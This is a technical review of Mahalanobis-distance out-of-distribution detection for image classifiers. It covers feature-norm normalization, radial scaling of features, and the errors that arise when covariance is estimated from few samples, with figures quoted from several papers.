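| DeiT3-B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 52.5% → 38.8% | 39.8% → 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 30.3% → 22.4% | 25.0% → 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 31.3% → 35.7% | 25.7% → 28.3% |

A third check is how widely the detector's wrong rejections of familiar images are spread across classes. With SwinV2-B, normalization raises the number of classes among the rejected ImageNet test images from 634 to 728. Random rejections would cover about 920 classes, so this closes roughly a third of the gap.

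Müller and Hein also plotted the new scores against the original feature norms. The correlation was much weaker, and the detector now detected OOD images with small feature norms. Some correlation can remain because the score uses only the feature's direction, which may itself be related to the norm.

Normalization therefore improves the model, but a network with a better fit is not always a better detector. After normalization, ConvNeXtV2-B has the highest deviation score of the eleven networks and the lowest FPR95 on NINCO.

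### Detection on 44 ImageNet networks

The main experiment covered 44 publicly available classifiers, from small ResNets to very large ViTs, and the five OOD sets that OpenOOD pairs with ImageNet. Averaged over all classifiers and OOD sets, FPR95 fell from 42.5% with the plain Mahalanobis distance to 34.9% with Mahalanobis++, and it fell for 41 of the 44 classifiers. On NINCO, the set with the fewest mislabeled images, it fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

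SwinV2-B improved to 31.3%, the same as the augreg ViT without normalization. A larger ConvNeXtV2 had the lowest figure on NINCO, 18.4%, down from 34.6%.

The biggest change came from a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Its mean FPR95 dropped from 95.5% to 44.5%. The mean improvement was 7.6 points across all 44 networks and about 6.6 points without this one.

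Gains were larger on the near-OOD sets, where the mean fell from 62.5% to 52.9%, than on the far-OOD sets, where it fell from 29.1% to 23.0%. The effect looks much smaller in AUROC, whose mean over the five sets rose from 89.1% to 91.2%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which matter little to someone who wants to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

Müller and Hein compared 16 detectors, and Mahalanobis++ had the lowest mean FPR95 on 30 of the 44 networks. The relative Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 41.8%, compared with 38.9% when the features were normalized. ViM, which combines the class scores with the part of the feature vector outside its main directions of variation, averaged 41.9%.

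Even with normalization, the Mahalanobis distance isn't the best choice on every test set. On SSB-hard, normalization lowered its FPR95 with SwinV2-B from 81.4% to 62.0%. The energy score, which is computed only from the network's class scores, reached 47.8%, not far above the roughly 40% that a perfect detector would get.

### Small images and noise

ℓ2 normalization also helps with CIFAR-100 as the training data. It lowered the mean FPR95 over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%, a drop about as large as on ImageNet. Every network improved, though by very different amounts. A small pretrained ViT went from 25.5% to 18.6%, while neither version is much use on a ResNet-34, which only went from 76.6% to 74.5%.

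The noise and blank-image tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues are a more direct check on the theory, because short feature vectors were the suspected cause of failure. Without normalization, the detector failed 10 of the 17 tests on SwinV2-B, 14 on the caption-trained ViT, and 5 on ConvNeXtV2-B. With normalization, it passed all 17 on each model.

Across the 39 networks for which Müller and Hein report these tests, normalization reduced the total number of failures from 354 to 129, out of a possible 663. Short features therefore account for much of the problem but not all of it. Twenty networks still fail at least one test, and 16 of those had no pretraining on a larger dataset. Without such pretraining, ConvNeXt-B goes from 16 failures to 15, and DeiT3-B goes from 14 to 15. Since normalization removes differences in feature length, the remaining failures must come from synthetic images whose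 feature directions resemble those of real images.

### Is direction alone enough?

Other detectors had already ignored the norm. The cosine score compares the direction of a feature vector with one representative per class, and a nearest-neighbour score compares it with individual training features. For unit vectors, the two are closely linked because the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the nearest neighbour is the training feature at the smallest angle.

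Müller and Hein ran both on NINCO. The nearest-neighbour version used the distance to the 1,000th closest normalized training feature.

| Detector | Uses the norm? | Uses the covariance? | Mean FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | No | No | 61.5% |
| Plain Mahalanobis | Yes | Yes | 53.8% |
| Cosine | No | No | 53.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | Yes | 42.9% |

The cosine score does about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance, so discarding the norm can't fully explain the gain, and the covariance must matter too. Cosine treats a 5-degree deviation the same in every direction, while the Mahalanobis distance gives it more weight in directions where class members vary little. With raw features, uneven norms distort the covariance estimate, so the Mahalanobis distance loses much of this advantage.

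Another detector, NNguide, multiplies a nearest-neighbour score by the energy score and averaged 55.1%. Compared with nearest neighbour, cosine and NNguide alone, Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 or tied for it on 42 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were an EfficientNet, where cosine had a lower FPR95 by about a point, and the contrastive ResNet-50, where NNguide had a lower one. Mahalanobis++ also takes few resources to run, since it stores a thousand means and one matrix, whereas a full nearest-neighbour search needs the features of over a million training images.

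### Earlier methods normalized during training

Earlier methods had applied the Mahalanobis distance to normalized features, but only in networks whose training also involved normalization. SSD (2021) trains a network with a contrastive loss, which depends only on the direction of the features. It then groups the training features into clusters and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. CIDER (2023) adds a loss term that spreads the classes apart on the sphere. It detects OOD inputs by nearest neighbours.

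Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ℓ2-normalized the features of ordinary ResNet classifiers during both training and testing, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the normalized features. This improved detection on an existing uncertainty benchmark and needed only a small fraction of its training time. Normalization also led to earlier neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point and the class means become equally long and equally far apart. Haas and colleagues link the collapse to better detection but don't claim that it fully explains the improvement.

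The loss in these methods ignores the length of a feature vector, so it does nothing to keep that length meaningful. Normalizing at test time therefore follows naturally from the training. For example, normalizing the features of the contrastive ResNet-50 raises its AUROC on NINCO from 48.2%, slightly worse than guessing, to 88.1%.

In an ordinary classifier, by contrast, the score for a class is w·z + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a bias. Doubling z doubles the first term and usually makes the softmax more confident. The loss therefore depends on the norm of z, and training could encode useful information in it. Removing the norm after training might easily do harm.

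There was even a theoretical argument against doing so. Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, trained networks whose class scores are cosines,

w·z / (‖w‖ ‖z‖),

and then applied Lee and colleagues' argument that a softmax over linear functions of the features suggests Gaussian classes. A cosine score is linear in z/‖z‖ but not in z, so in these networks the normalized features could plausibly be Gaussian and the raw ones could not. In a network trained on house numbers, normalizing the last features did reduce the overlap between ID and OOD distances considerably.

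The same reasoning favors leaving an ordinary classifier's features unnormalized, because its class scores are linear in the raw z. But the argument is weak in both cases, because a softmax is compatible with many distributions besides the Gaussian. For the ImageNet networks, the measured tails and class variances favor normalization, contrary to the theory.

Müller and Hein also compare their method with SSD+, a version of SSD that uses class labels. A ResNet-50 trained with SSD+ for 700 epochs had an FPR95 of about 66%, compared with 18.4% for the large ConvNeXtV2 with Mahalanobis++. The networks and their pretraining differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of normalization, but it does illustrate the practical appeal of a post-hoc method, which can be applied to whatever network is currently strongest.

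### Where normalization makes detection worse

With normalization, three of the 44 networks got worse on average across the five OOD sets. Two are augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a base-size network that went from 25.7% to 28.3% and a large one that went from 21.0% to 23.9%. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50, which went from 49.5% to 52.0%.

Normalization makes detection only slightly worse on the two augreg networks, but their Mahalanobis detectors were among the best to begin with. Müller and Hein point out that these networks' features are already close to Gaussian, so normalization has little to correct. This explains why detection doesn't improve, but not why it gets worse.

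ResNet-50's modest average combines two large changes in opposite directions. The figures below are for ResNet-50 and two deeper ResNets, with near-OOD and far-OOD sets shown separately.

| Network | Mahalanobis, near-OOD | Mahalanobis, far-OOD | Relative, near-OOD | Relative, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% → 65.4% | 32.2% → 43.0% | 64.6% → 62.4% | 61.2% → 75.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1% → 58.7% | 27.7% → 33.4% | 62.8% → 59.9% | 50.8% → 71.4% |
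| ResNet-152 | 71.3% → 55.5% | 26.5% → 26.9% | 60.6% → 58.6% | 45.9% → 68.7% |

On all three ResNets, normalization improves detection of OOD images that resemble the training classes but worsens detection of clearly different ones (far-OOD). The harm on far-OOD images is severe for the relative Mahalanobis distance, where the average over the five sets rises by 8 to 13 points. For mainly detecting far-OOD inputs with an ordinary ResNet, the raw features and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance are a better choice.

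Normalization improved the relative distance on 39 of the 44 networks. The five exceptions are these three ResNets and the same two augreg ViTs. It is unclear why normalization hurts the relative distance so much more than the ordinary distance on the ResNets.

### What is lost when the norm carries signal

The Gaussian model itself gives one reason why discarding the norm can hurt. Return to the example with 1,024 Gaussian features, a squared distance of 100 between the origin and each class mean, and a threshold of about 1,100. For a typical class member z, zᵀΣ⁻¹z is about 1,124 and zᵀΣ⁻¹μ is about 100, so its squared distance is

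1,124 − 2 × 100 + 100 = 1,024,

and the detector accepts it. If an OOD input has the same direction but a feature vector 10% longer, its squared distance is

1.1² × 1,124 − 2 × 1.1 × 100 + 100 ≈ 1,240,

and the plain detector rejects it. Mahalanobis++ can't tell the two apart.

When the norms of ID features hardly vary, even a slightly unusual norm is good evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Normalization removes that evidence, so it should hurt detection most where the Gaussian model already fits, which might explain the augreg losses. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, though. If the augreg ViT detected many OOD images by their norm, we would expect its scores to correlate with the feature norm, but they show no correlation.

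The ResNet results could have a similar cause. The plain distance grows with the feature norm, so OOD images with large norms are easier to detect. If many far-OOD images have large norms on these networks, normalization would remove the difference that helps detect them.

The norm can carry far more signal in a network trained to make it informative. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, normalize the features during training but use the norm before normalization as the OOD score, with short vectors counting as unfamiliar. Their explanation starts from ordinary training, where the loss pushes all norms towards the same value as neural collapse sets in. A norm that is the same for every image can't help with detection. (The ImageNet networks whose norms vary widely are evidently far from this state.)

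With a normalization step, the loss L no longer depends on the length of z. Its gradient therefore has no component along z:

(∂L/∂z) · z = 0.

Any change in z that follows the gradient is perpendicular to z and therefore makes it longer. For example, a perpendicular step of 0.1 lengthens a vector of length 1 to √1.01, or about 1.005. Over many steps, the feature vectors that training adjusts most grow longest. Haas and colleagues argue that these adjustments mostly fit patterns shared by many training images, so a long feature vector indicates familiar content. In their measurements, the CIFAR-10 test images with the longest features at the end of training were also those whose features had changed most. After only 60 epochs, the feature norm of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 separated ID images from house numbers with an AUROC of 97.4% and from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 88.7%.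 Haas and colleagues note that the link between norm and familiarity may not hold for every network and dataset.

In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of discarding the feature norm. They also train with normalized features, but skip the normalization when computing the OOD score. In a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, the mean norm was 0.90 for ID images and 0.15 for OOD images, a ratio of 6. With ordinary training, the means were 6.16 and 5.43, a ratio of 1.13.

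The score here was the softmax confidence rather than the Mahalanobis distance. A short feature vector gives class scores close to zero, so the softmax is nearly flat and the confidence is low. Normalizing before scoring stretches a typical OOD vector almost sevenfold and a typical ID vector hardly at all, which makes the network overconfident on OOD inputs again. The mean FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%, close to the 53.4% of an ordinarily trained network.

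The comparison helps to explain why post-hoc normalization usually helps. ID and OOD norms differ so little on average in the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 that normalization removes little useful signal. In the network trained with T2FNorm, most of the signal is in the norm. Whether to normalize at test time therefore depends on how training affected the norm, and the answer can differ even between networks trained with normalization. The Mahalanobis distance works on the contrastive ResNet-50 only with normalized features, while T2FNorm's confidence score needs raw ones.

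What is normalized during training also matters. LogitNorm, an earlier method, normalizes the class scores instead of the features. In the same ResNet-18, it gave a ratio of 2.8 between ID and OOD norms. Regmi and colleagues found that it also pushes the last layer's weights towards zero. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, report that it makes the features collapse.

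A detector can also use direction and length separately. Noh and colleagues compute the Mahalanobis distance from normalized features in the last layer, combine it with distances from earlier layers, and divide the feature norm by the result. An input then scores as familiar if its features are long and lie close to a class. This method relies on cosine training, which makes OOD features short. On the many ImageNet networks where natural OOD images have longer features than ID images, using the norm this way would raise the familiarity scores of OOD images relative to ID images. Janiak and colleagues keep an adjustable part of the norm inside the Mahalanobis distance and report better detection than with full normalization.

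## Keeping part of the norm: radial scaling

Mahalanobis++ discards the feature norm completely. On most of the 44 ImageNet networks this improves detection, but on the augreg ViTs, whose norms were well behaved to begin with, it makes detection slightly worse. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, an early version of *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, proposed a middle course. Their radial scaling divides each feature vector by a power of its norm,

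φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

The direction stays the same and the norm becomes ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives the unit vectors of Mahalanobis++. Values in between keep part of the variation in norm.

### What β does to the norms

Take two feature vectors with norms of 20 and 40.

| β | Norm of the shorter vector | Norm of the longer vector | Ratio, longer to shorter |
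|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 400 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.47 | 6.32 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.224 | 0.158 | 0.71 |

A negative β exaggerates the difference in length, and a β between 0 and 1 reduces it. A β above 1 makes the longer vector the shorter one.

Radial scaling changes Mahalanobis distances only by changing the relative lengths of the feature vectors. Multiplying every vector by the same constant multiplies Σ by the constant squared and leaves all the distances unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, radial scaling multiplies the spread of the norms by |1 − β|, which shrinks to zero at β = 1 and then grows again. At β = 2 the norms are as spread out as they were at β = 0, but in reverse order. On their conference slides, Janiak and colleagues describe a larger β as contracting the norms and tightening the clusters, which is too loose a description to predict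 what the detector will do.

The choice of β also changes which unfamiliar inputs the detector wrongly accepts. In the earlier example with 1,024 features, the plain detector accepted an unfamiliar input once its feature vector was 16% shorter. If the scaled features had the same distances as in that example, the vector would have to be 29% shorter at β = 0.5, but only 8% shorter at β = −1. At β = 1, shortening the vector would not get the input accepted, and at β = 1.5 the vector would have to be 40% longer. A β above 1 should therefore catch blank images, which tend to have short features, but it may miss OOD images with unusually long features.

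For any β other than 1, one can recover the original vector from the scaled one, so the map loses no information. It changes the relative influence of the norm and the direction on the distance.

The two versions of the paper differ on the order of the steps. In the later version, the detector computes its covariance from the scaled features, as Mahalanobis++ does. The earlier version, *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, describes whitening the features first (rescaling them so that the shared covariance becomes the identity), then applying φ_β to the whitened features and class means and measuring Euclidean distance. At β = 1 that procedure would give a cosine score in the whitened space, which is a different detector from Mahalanobis++. Both versions report the same error rates at β = 1, so the difference is probably in the write-up, not the experiments.

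### Two measurements of the training features

Trying several values of β and keeping the best would require a sample of the OOD inputs, so Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to choose β from ID data alone. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* predicted it with a regression on properties of the training features. Fitting the regression still takes some OOD data, because it requires cases where the best β is already known. The later version replaces the regression with a rule that uses two measurements and has no coefficients to fit.

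The first measurement is the local intrinsic dimension, m. This is roughly the number of directions in which the data extend around a given point. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper have three coordinates but a local dimension of 2. The dimension determines how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance, since doubling the radius around a point takes in about 4 times as many neighbours on a sheet and 2^m times as many in m dimensions. If r_j is the distance from z to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

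LID(z) = −[ (1/k) ∑ⱼ log(r_j / r_k) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k.

For neighbours spread evenly in m dimensions, the average of log(r_k / r_j) is about 1/m, so an average of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20. Janiak and colleagues use k = 50 and average the estimate over a held-out part of the ImageNet training set.

Radial scaling with β ≠ 1 is smooth and reversible, so it can't change the true dimension of a surface. When the estimate m changes across these values of β, it must be because scaling alters which fifty points are nearest and how far away they are. The estimate therefore describes neighbourhoods of a certain size rather than a fixed property of the network.

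The second measurement is the slope s of the within-class spectrum. Sort the eigenvalues of the within-class scatter matrix, which is the shared covariance up to a constant factor, from largest to smallest. Then fit a straight line to their logarithms:

log λᵢ ≈ a + s·i.

The slope s is negative because the eigenvalues fall. With 768 features, a slope of −0.005 means the fitted variance drops by a factor of about 46 from the first direction to the last. A steep slope means most of the variation within classes is in relatively few directions.

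Multiplying all the features by a constant changes neither m nor s. This is the desired behavior, because the constant doesn't affect the detector either.

### The proxy and the turning-point rule

The rule combines the two numbers into a proxy,

P(β) = m(β) · |s(β)|.

For example, with m = 20 and s = −0.005, P is 0.1. To choose β, one computes P at each value on a grid from −2 to 2 and looks for the most pronounced turning point away from the ends. This is the interior value of β at which P lies farthest, above or below, from a baseline equal to the average of P at the two ends. If P is 0.08 at β = −2 and 0.10 at β = 2, the baseline is 0.09. The rule would then choose β = 0.5, where P peaks at 0.13, over β = −1, where P dips to 0.07.

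For most networks the curve is an upside-down U, so the rule selects its maximum. For some, including ViTs, the curve is U-shaped and the rule selects its minimum. Janiak and colleagues exclude the ends of the grid because an optimum there may only reflect where the grid stops.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* also normalizes features partially, with an adjustable exponent. It tunes the exponent without real OOD data, using pseudo-OOD samples made by masking some of the class scores of ID inputs. Its detector measures the curvature of an energy function of the class scores instead of a distance. The full detector improved average AUROC by 1.63% and lowered FPR95 by 2.30% compared with earlier methods. Those gains come from the curvature score and the normalization together, so they only indirectly support keeping part of the norm in a Mahalanobis detector.

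### Results

Janiak and colleagues tested the rule on twelve transformer backbones (pretrained networks that supply the features) and the five OOD sets that OpenOOD pairs with ImageNet. They also report results for a larger set of 21 backbones, some without final fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. The figures are mean FPR95.

| Distance | Backbones | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
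| Relative Mahalanobis | 12 | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 21 | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 21 | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

The chosen β is best in every row, but the margins are small. It beats ℓ2 normalization by 0.7 points on the twelve backbones and by 0.4 on the 21. Most of the gain on the twelve comes from the near-OOD sets, where FPR95 falls from 59.0% to 57.8%. On the far-OOD sets, it falls from 20.6% to 20.2%.

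The results vary greatly across backbones. With the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, the chosen β has a lower FPR95 than ℓ2 normalization on 13 of the 21 backbones, the same on two and a higher one on six. Three backbones account for all of the average gain. On the other 18, FPR95 averages 37.8% with the chosen β and 37.7% with ℓ2 normalization.

Two of those three are augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, the same kind of network on which Müller and Hein found that normalization made detection worse. On the base-size ViT, FPR95 is 35.7% with the raw features, 38.7% with ℓ2 normalization and 35.8% with the chosen β. On the large one, the figures are 25.3%, 28.2% and 25.3%. The rule doesn't improve on the raw features in either case, but it avoids the increase in FPR95 that ℓ2 normalization causes. For what appears to be the same base-size network, Müller and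 Hein report an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO with the raw features and a classification accuracy of 84.5%, while Janiak and colleagues report 40.5% and 78.5%. The two set-ups must differ in some way, perhaps in how the images were prepared, so the levels are not comparable across the papers.

The third backbone is EVA02, a transformer pretrained to fill in masked parts of images and not fine-tuned for classification. ℓ2 normalization alone lowers its FPR95 from 53.4% to 44.6%, and the chosen β lowers it to 40.6%. The rule's worst result is on a larger, fine-tuned EVA02, where it gives 40.2%, compared with 37.0% for the raw features and 37.8% for the normalized ones.

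So the rule is useful mostly because it protects against the occasional network where full normalization is a mistake, since a user without OOD data has no direct way to identify those networks. For a typical network, the rule makes little difference.

### How much the best β varies

Janiak and colleagues also used the OOD data to search for the β that minimizes FPR95, trying values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. The best β varied widely within that range, depending on both the network and the OOD set. Moderate positive values often worked well, but the best value was large in some cases and negative in others.

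*Dissecting Mahalanobis* reports error rates for this best-case choice, which average about 33.9% over the same twelve backbones. Knowing the best β would therefore lower the average error by another 1.4 points beyond the rule. The older regression averaged about 35.1%, slightly better than the rule that replaced it. If different OOD sets need different values of β, no single value per network can reach the best case. Janiak and colleagues list the use of one global β as a limitation of the method, as well as having tested it only on vision networks with ImageNet as the ID data.

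They compare against β = 0 and β = 1, the two fixed settings already in use. A fixed compromise such as β = 0.5 would be a harder test. It requires no extra computation and would also keep part of the norm on the augreg ViTs.

### Low across networks, high within one

The proxy m|s| was originally a way to predict which networks suit a Mahalanobis detector. With unscaled features, its rank correlation with FPR95 across networks is 0.85 for the ordinary distance and 0.72 for the relative distance, so the detector tends to accept fewer OOD inputs on networks with a low m|s|.

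The slides give this correlation as −0.85, but they also state that a lower m|s| goes with a lower FPR95, which implies a positive correlation. The −0.85 is probably the correlation between FPR95 and the signed product of m and s, which the slides plot at values between about −0.13 and −0.07. A smaller m|s| means a signed product closer to zero, and therefore higher, so the signed product correlates negatively with FPR95. For m|s| as defined, the correlation is +0.85, in agreement with the paper.

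A figure of 0.85 is high, but it probably overstates how well the proxy works, because Janiak and colleagues arrived at the product after trying more than a dozen measures of feature geometry on only about twenty networks. Their explanation is also incomplete. They argue that data with a low local dimension need compact classes with a steep spectrum, while data with a high local dimension can have a shallower one because the extra directions help to isolate OOD inputs. This would explain why m and |s| can trade off against each other. But at any fixed m, the product is smallest when the spectrum is flat, so the argument gives no reason to expect a steep spectrum to help.

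The larger difficulty is that, for most networks, the rule picks the β that makes P(β) largest. If a low m|s| goes with good detection, one would expect the best β to be the one that makes P(β) smallest. Janiak and colleagues reply that a correlation across networks at β = 0 need not determine the best β within one network.

The reply is statistically sound. Networks differ in architecture, pretraining data and much else, and a pattern produced by those differences can vanish or reverse when only β changes. But then the correlation of 0.85 doesn't support the rule, and the only evidence for it is its detection results. One of the ViT plots on the slides suggests that the connection is loose within a network. As β goes from −2 to 2, FPR95 on NINCO changes by close to 20 points, while the signed product stays at about −0.09, so any signal the rule uses there is a very small change in the product.

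### Splitting the score into size and stretch

To explain why ID geometry should be informative at all, Janiak and colleagues break the Mahalanobis distance into two factors. Let δ be the deviation of a scaled feature vector from its nearest class mean, and let λᵢ be the variance of the scaled features along the i-th eigenvector of Σ. Then

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = ‖δ‖² · W, where W = ∑ᵢ pᵢ / λᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of the squared length of δ that lies along eigenvector i. The first factor is the size of the deviation in ordinary Euclidean terms. The second, the stretch, is a weighted average of the inverse variances, and it is large when the deviation points in directions where the training data hardly vary.

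The two-dimensional class from the beginning, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, makes this concrete. All three of these points lie 2 units from the mean:

| Direction of the deviation | Size ‖δ‖² | Stretch W | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Diagonal, at 45 degrees | 4 | 2.125 | 8.5 |
| Vertical | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The factorization is exact for any distance of this form. The relative Mahalanobis distance has two terms, and each must be factored separately.

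Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variance of a sum has a standard decomposition. With S for the squared distance, and the variance taken over ID inputs,

Var(log S) = Var(log ‖δ‖²) + Var(log W) + 2 Cov(log ‖δ‖², log W).

Janiak and colleagues call the left side the instability of the score. If the features were exactly Gaussian with a shared covariance, the instability would be about 2/d, or 0.002 with 1,024 features. In the earlier example, where half the classes had covariance 0.5Σ and half had 1.5Σ, typical squared distances were 512 and 1,536, and the instability is about 0.30. Nearly all of it comes from size, because the tight and loose classes have the same shape and therefore the same distribution of stretch.

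In real networks, both variances differ a lot across networks and values of β, and the covariance term is usually negative. This sign is expected because an unusually long deviation most likely extends far along the high-variance directions, which contribute least to the stretch. The two factors then partly cancel.

The decomposition helps explain why the best β differs between networks. In the examples that Janiak and colleagues plot, instability rises with β in a ViT and falls with β in CLIP, which was pretrained on images with captions, and in BEiTv2, which learned from masked images. This broadly matches the detection results, where full normalization hurts two of the augreg ViTs and helps the CLIP and BEiTv2 networks. Within each network, a formula using log m, |s| and the curvature of the within-class spectrum follows the instability curve well, but its three coefficients must be fitted.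 The product m|s| is a cruder summary that needs no fitting.

Janiak and colleagues also rotated the deviations, spread them more evenly over the eigenvectors and altered the eigenvalues, and each time the variance of the stretch changed as they had predicted. The stretch depends only on pᵢ and λᵢ, so these experiments mainly confirm the algebra. The link between instability and detection is much less certain, because instability describes only ID inputs. A score that was 1 for every input would have zero instability and detect nothing. Lowering the instability helps only if the OOD scores don't also move towards the ID scores, and no measurement on ID data can guarantee that.

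The factorization also requires Σ to be invertible after scaling. Janiak and colleagues ensure this by regularizing the matrix, which matters far more when the training set is small.

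## Singular and noisy covariance estimates from few samples

Heavy tails, varying norms and unequal class spreads are all forms of misfit. To isolate estimation error, suppose that every class is Gaussian and that all classes share the covariance Σ. Let Σ̂ be the estimate of Σ from n training inputs in C classes, where each input has d features.

### Fewer samples than features

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) studies a chatbot that must recognize 12 kinds of request from five examples of each and flag any other request as unfamiliar. Its language model computes 768 features per request, so the detector must estimate a 768 × 768 covariance matrix from 60 feature vectors.

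Within each class, the five deviations from the class mean sum to zero, so at most four are linearly independent. The 12 classes together therefore span at most 48 dimensions. In general, the rank of Σ̂ is at most n − C, or n − 1 if a single overall mean replaces the class means. The training deviations are zero in the other 720 dimensions, so the estimated variance there is zero and Σ̂ has no inverse.

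The true variance in those dimensions is not zero, but sixty points are too few to estimate it. If the detector used these zero estimates, even the smallest deviation in an unspanned direction would produce an infinite distance, and the detector would reject every new input, including in-distribution ones.

### Why the pseudoinverse is a poor repair

The usual workaround is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero. It is null on the directions that the data do not span, as *High dimensional gaussian classification* (2008) notes in defining it. The squared distance becomes a sum over 48 directions, and the other 720 get no weight. An input that differs from a class mean only along these 720 directions has a distance of zero, the most in-distribution score possible, however far it is from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance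 is supposed to give the most weight to directions in which class members hardly vary, but the pseudoinverse gives no weight to directions in which the estimated variance is zero.

The 48 remaining directions also get the wrong weight. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 768 directions. All of the training deviations' squared length falls within the 48 directions they span, so the estimated variances there average 12.8 instead of 1. The mean squared distance from a new ID input to its own class is then about 4.8, compared with about 768 under the true covariance.

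Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved that when d is at least n − 1, the pseudoinverse puts every training point at the same distance from the overall mean, whatever the data. The same argument works with class means, and with five examples per class, every training point has a squared distance of exactly 48 from its class mean. The training distances therefore contain no information about the features, and are ten times as large as those of new ID inputs. With a threshold of 48, an OOD input shifted in a random direction would need a shift of about 91 to reach the threshold on average, while a typical class member is about 28 from its mean.

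Setting the threshold on fresh data would avoid that mistake but would not recover the lost signal. A random shift of length 12 raises the squared distance by 3.7 standard deviations of the ID score with the true mean and covariance, but by only 0.7 with the pseudoinverse. The loss also occurs in practice. Using the same network, Talur and colleagues measured an AUROC of 98.9% when they computed the covariance from about 30,000 points and 85.0% when they used 60.

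### Invertible but noisy

Once n − C reaches d, Σ̂ normally has an inverse, but the estimate can still be bad. Suppose a single class has d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, roughly the values for one CIFAR-10 class and a large ResNet. We can assume the true variance is 1 in every direction, because rescaling the features to make Σ the identity doesn't change the distances when Σ̂ is invertible.

The eigenvalues of Σ̂ should all be 1, but for large samples they spread over the range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (Gavish, Talmon and colleagues, 2019) uses this result from random matrix theory to study the same distance. Here d/n is 0.4, so the estimated variances run from about 0.14 to about 2.7. The lowest ones are too low because the last eigenvector is selected, from all the directions in a 2,000-dimensional space, as the one along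 which these 5,000 points happen to vary least. New points vary as much in that direction as in any other.

Inversion makes the errors lopsided. If one variance is estimated at 0.5 and another at 1.5, their average is still 1, but their inverses are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. In the example, a direction with an estimated variance of 0.14 gets more than seven times its proper weight, while one with an estimated variance of 2.67 gets a little over a third of its proper weight. The average weight across all directions is about 1/(1 − d/n), or 1.67.

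Dropping the directions with small eigenvalues may reduce noise, but it can also discard signal. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, argue that near-zero eigenvalues mostly magnify unused features and add noise. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, fitted a Gaussian to the features of flawless manufactured items and used it to look for defective ones. Their best layer gave an AUROC of 96.7%. Removing the lowest-variance directions, which together held 1% of the variance, reduced it to 93.4%, while keeping only those directions gave 96.1%.

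### Training points look closer than new ones

The average squared distance of the training points follows directly from the definition of Σ̂. If δᵢ is the deviation of training point i from the mean, then

(1/n) ∑ᵢ δᵢᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ δᵢ = tr(Σ̂⁻¹ Σ̂) = d.

This holds for any data, Gaussian or not, so an average training distance of d is no evidence of a good fit.

A new point played no part in the estimate. Two facts about Gaussian samples give its expected distance. The average of Σ̂⁻¹ over many training samples is n/(n − d − 2) times Σ⁻¹. The new point's deviation from the estimated mean has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ, where the extra 1/n comes from the error in the mean, and is independent of Σ̂. Multiplying the two factors by d gives

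mean squared distance of a new ID point = d(n + 1) / (n − d − 2).

*Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, 2026) gives the full distribution, which is a rescaled F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom. Its mean agrees with this formula.

With d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, the mean squared distance is about 3,336 for new ID points and exactly 2,000 for training points. The gap is about ten standard deviations of the new points' squared distances, although both groups come from the same Gaussian.

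A threshold set on the training distances would therefore reject practically every new ID input. Training distances follow a rescaled Beta distribution, according to *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019), and in this example their standard deviation is about 49, so a threshold that accepts 95% of training points would be near 2,080. The theoretical chi-squared threshold of about 2,105 is no better, since it ignores the error in Σ̂. With the pseudoinverse and 60 points, the detector instead accepted nearly everything.

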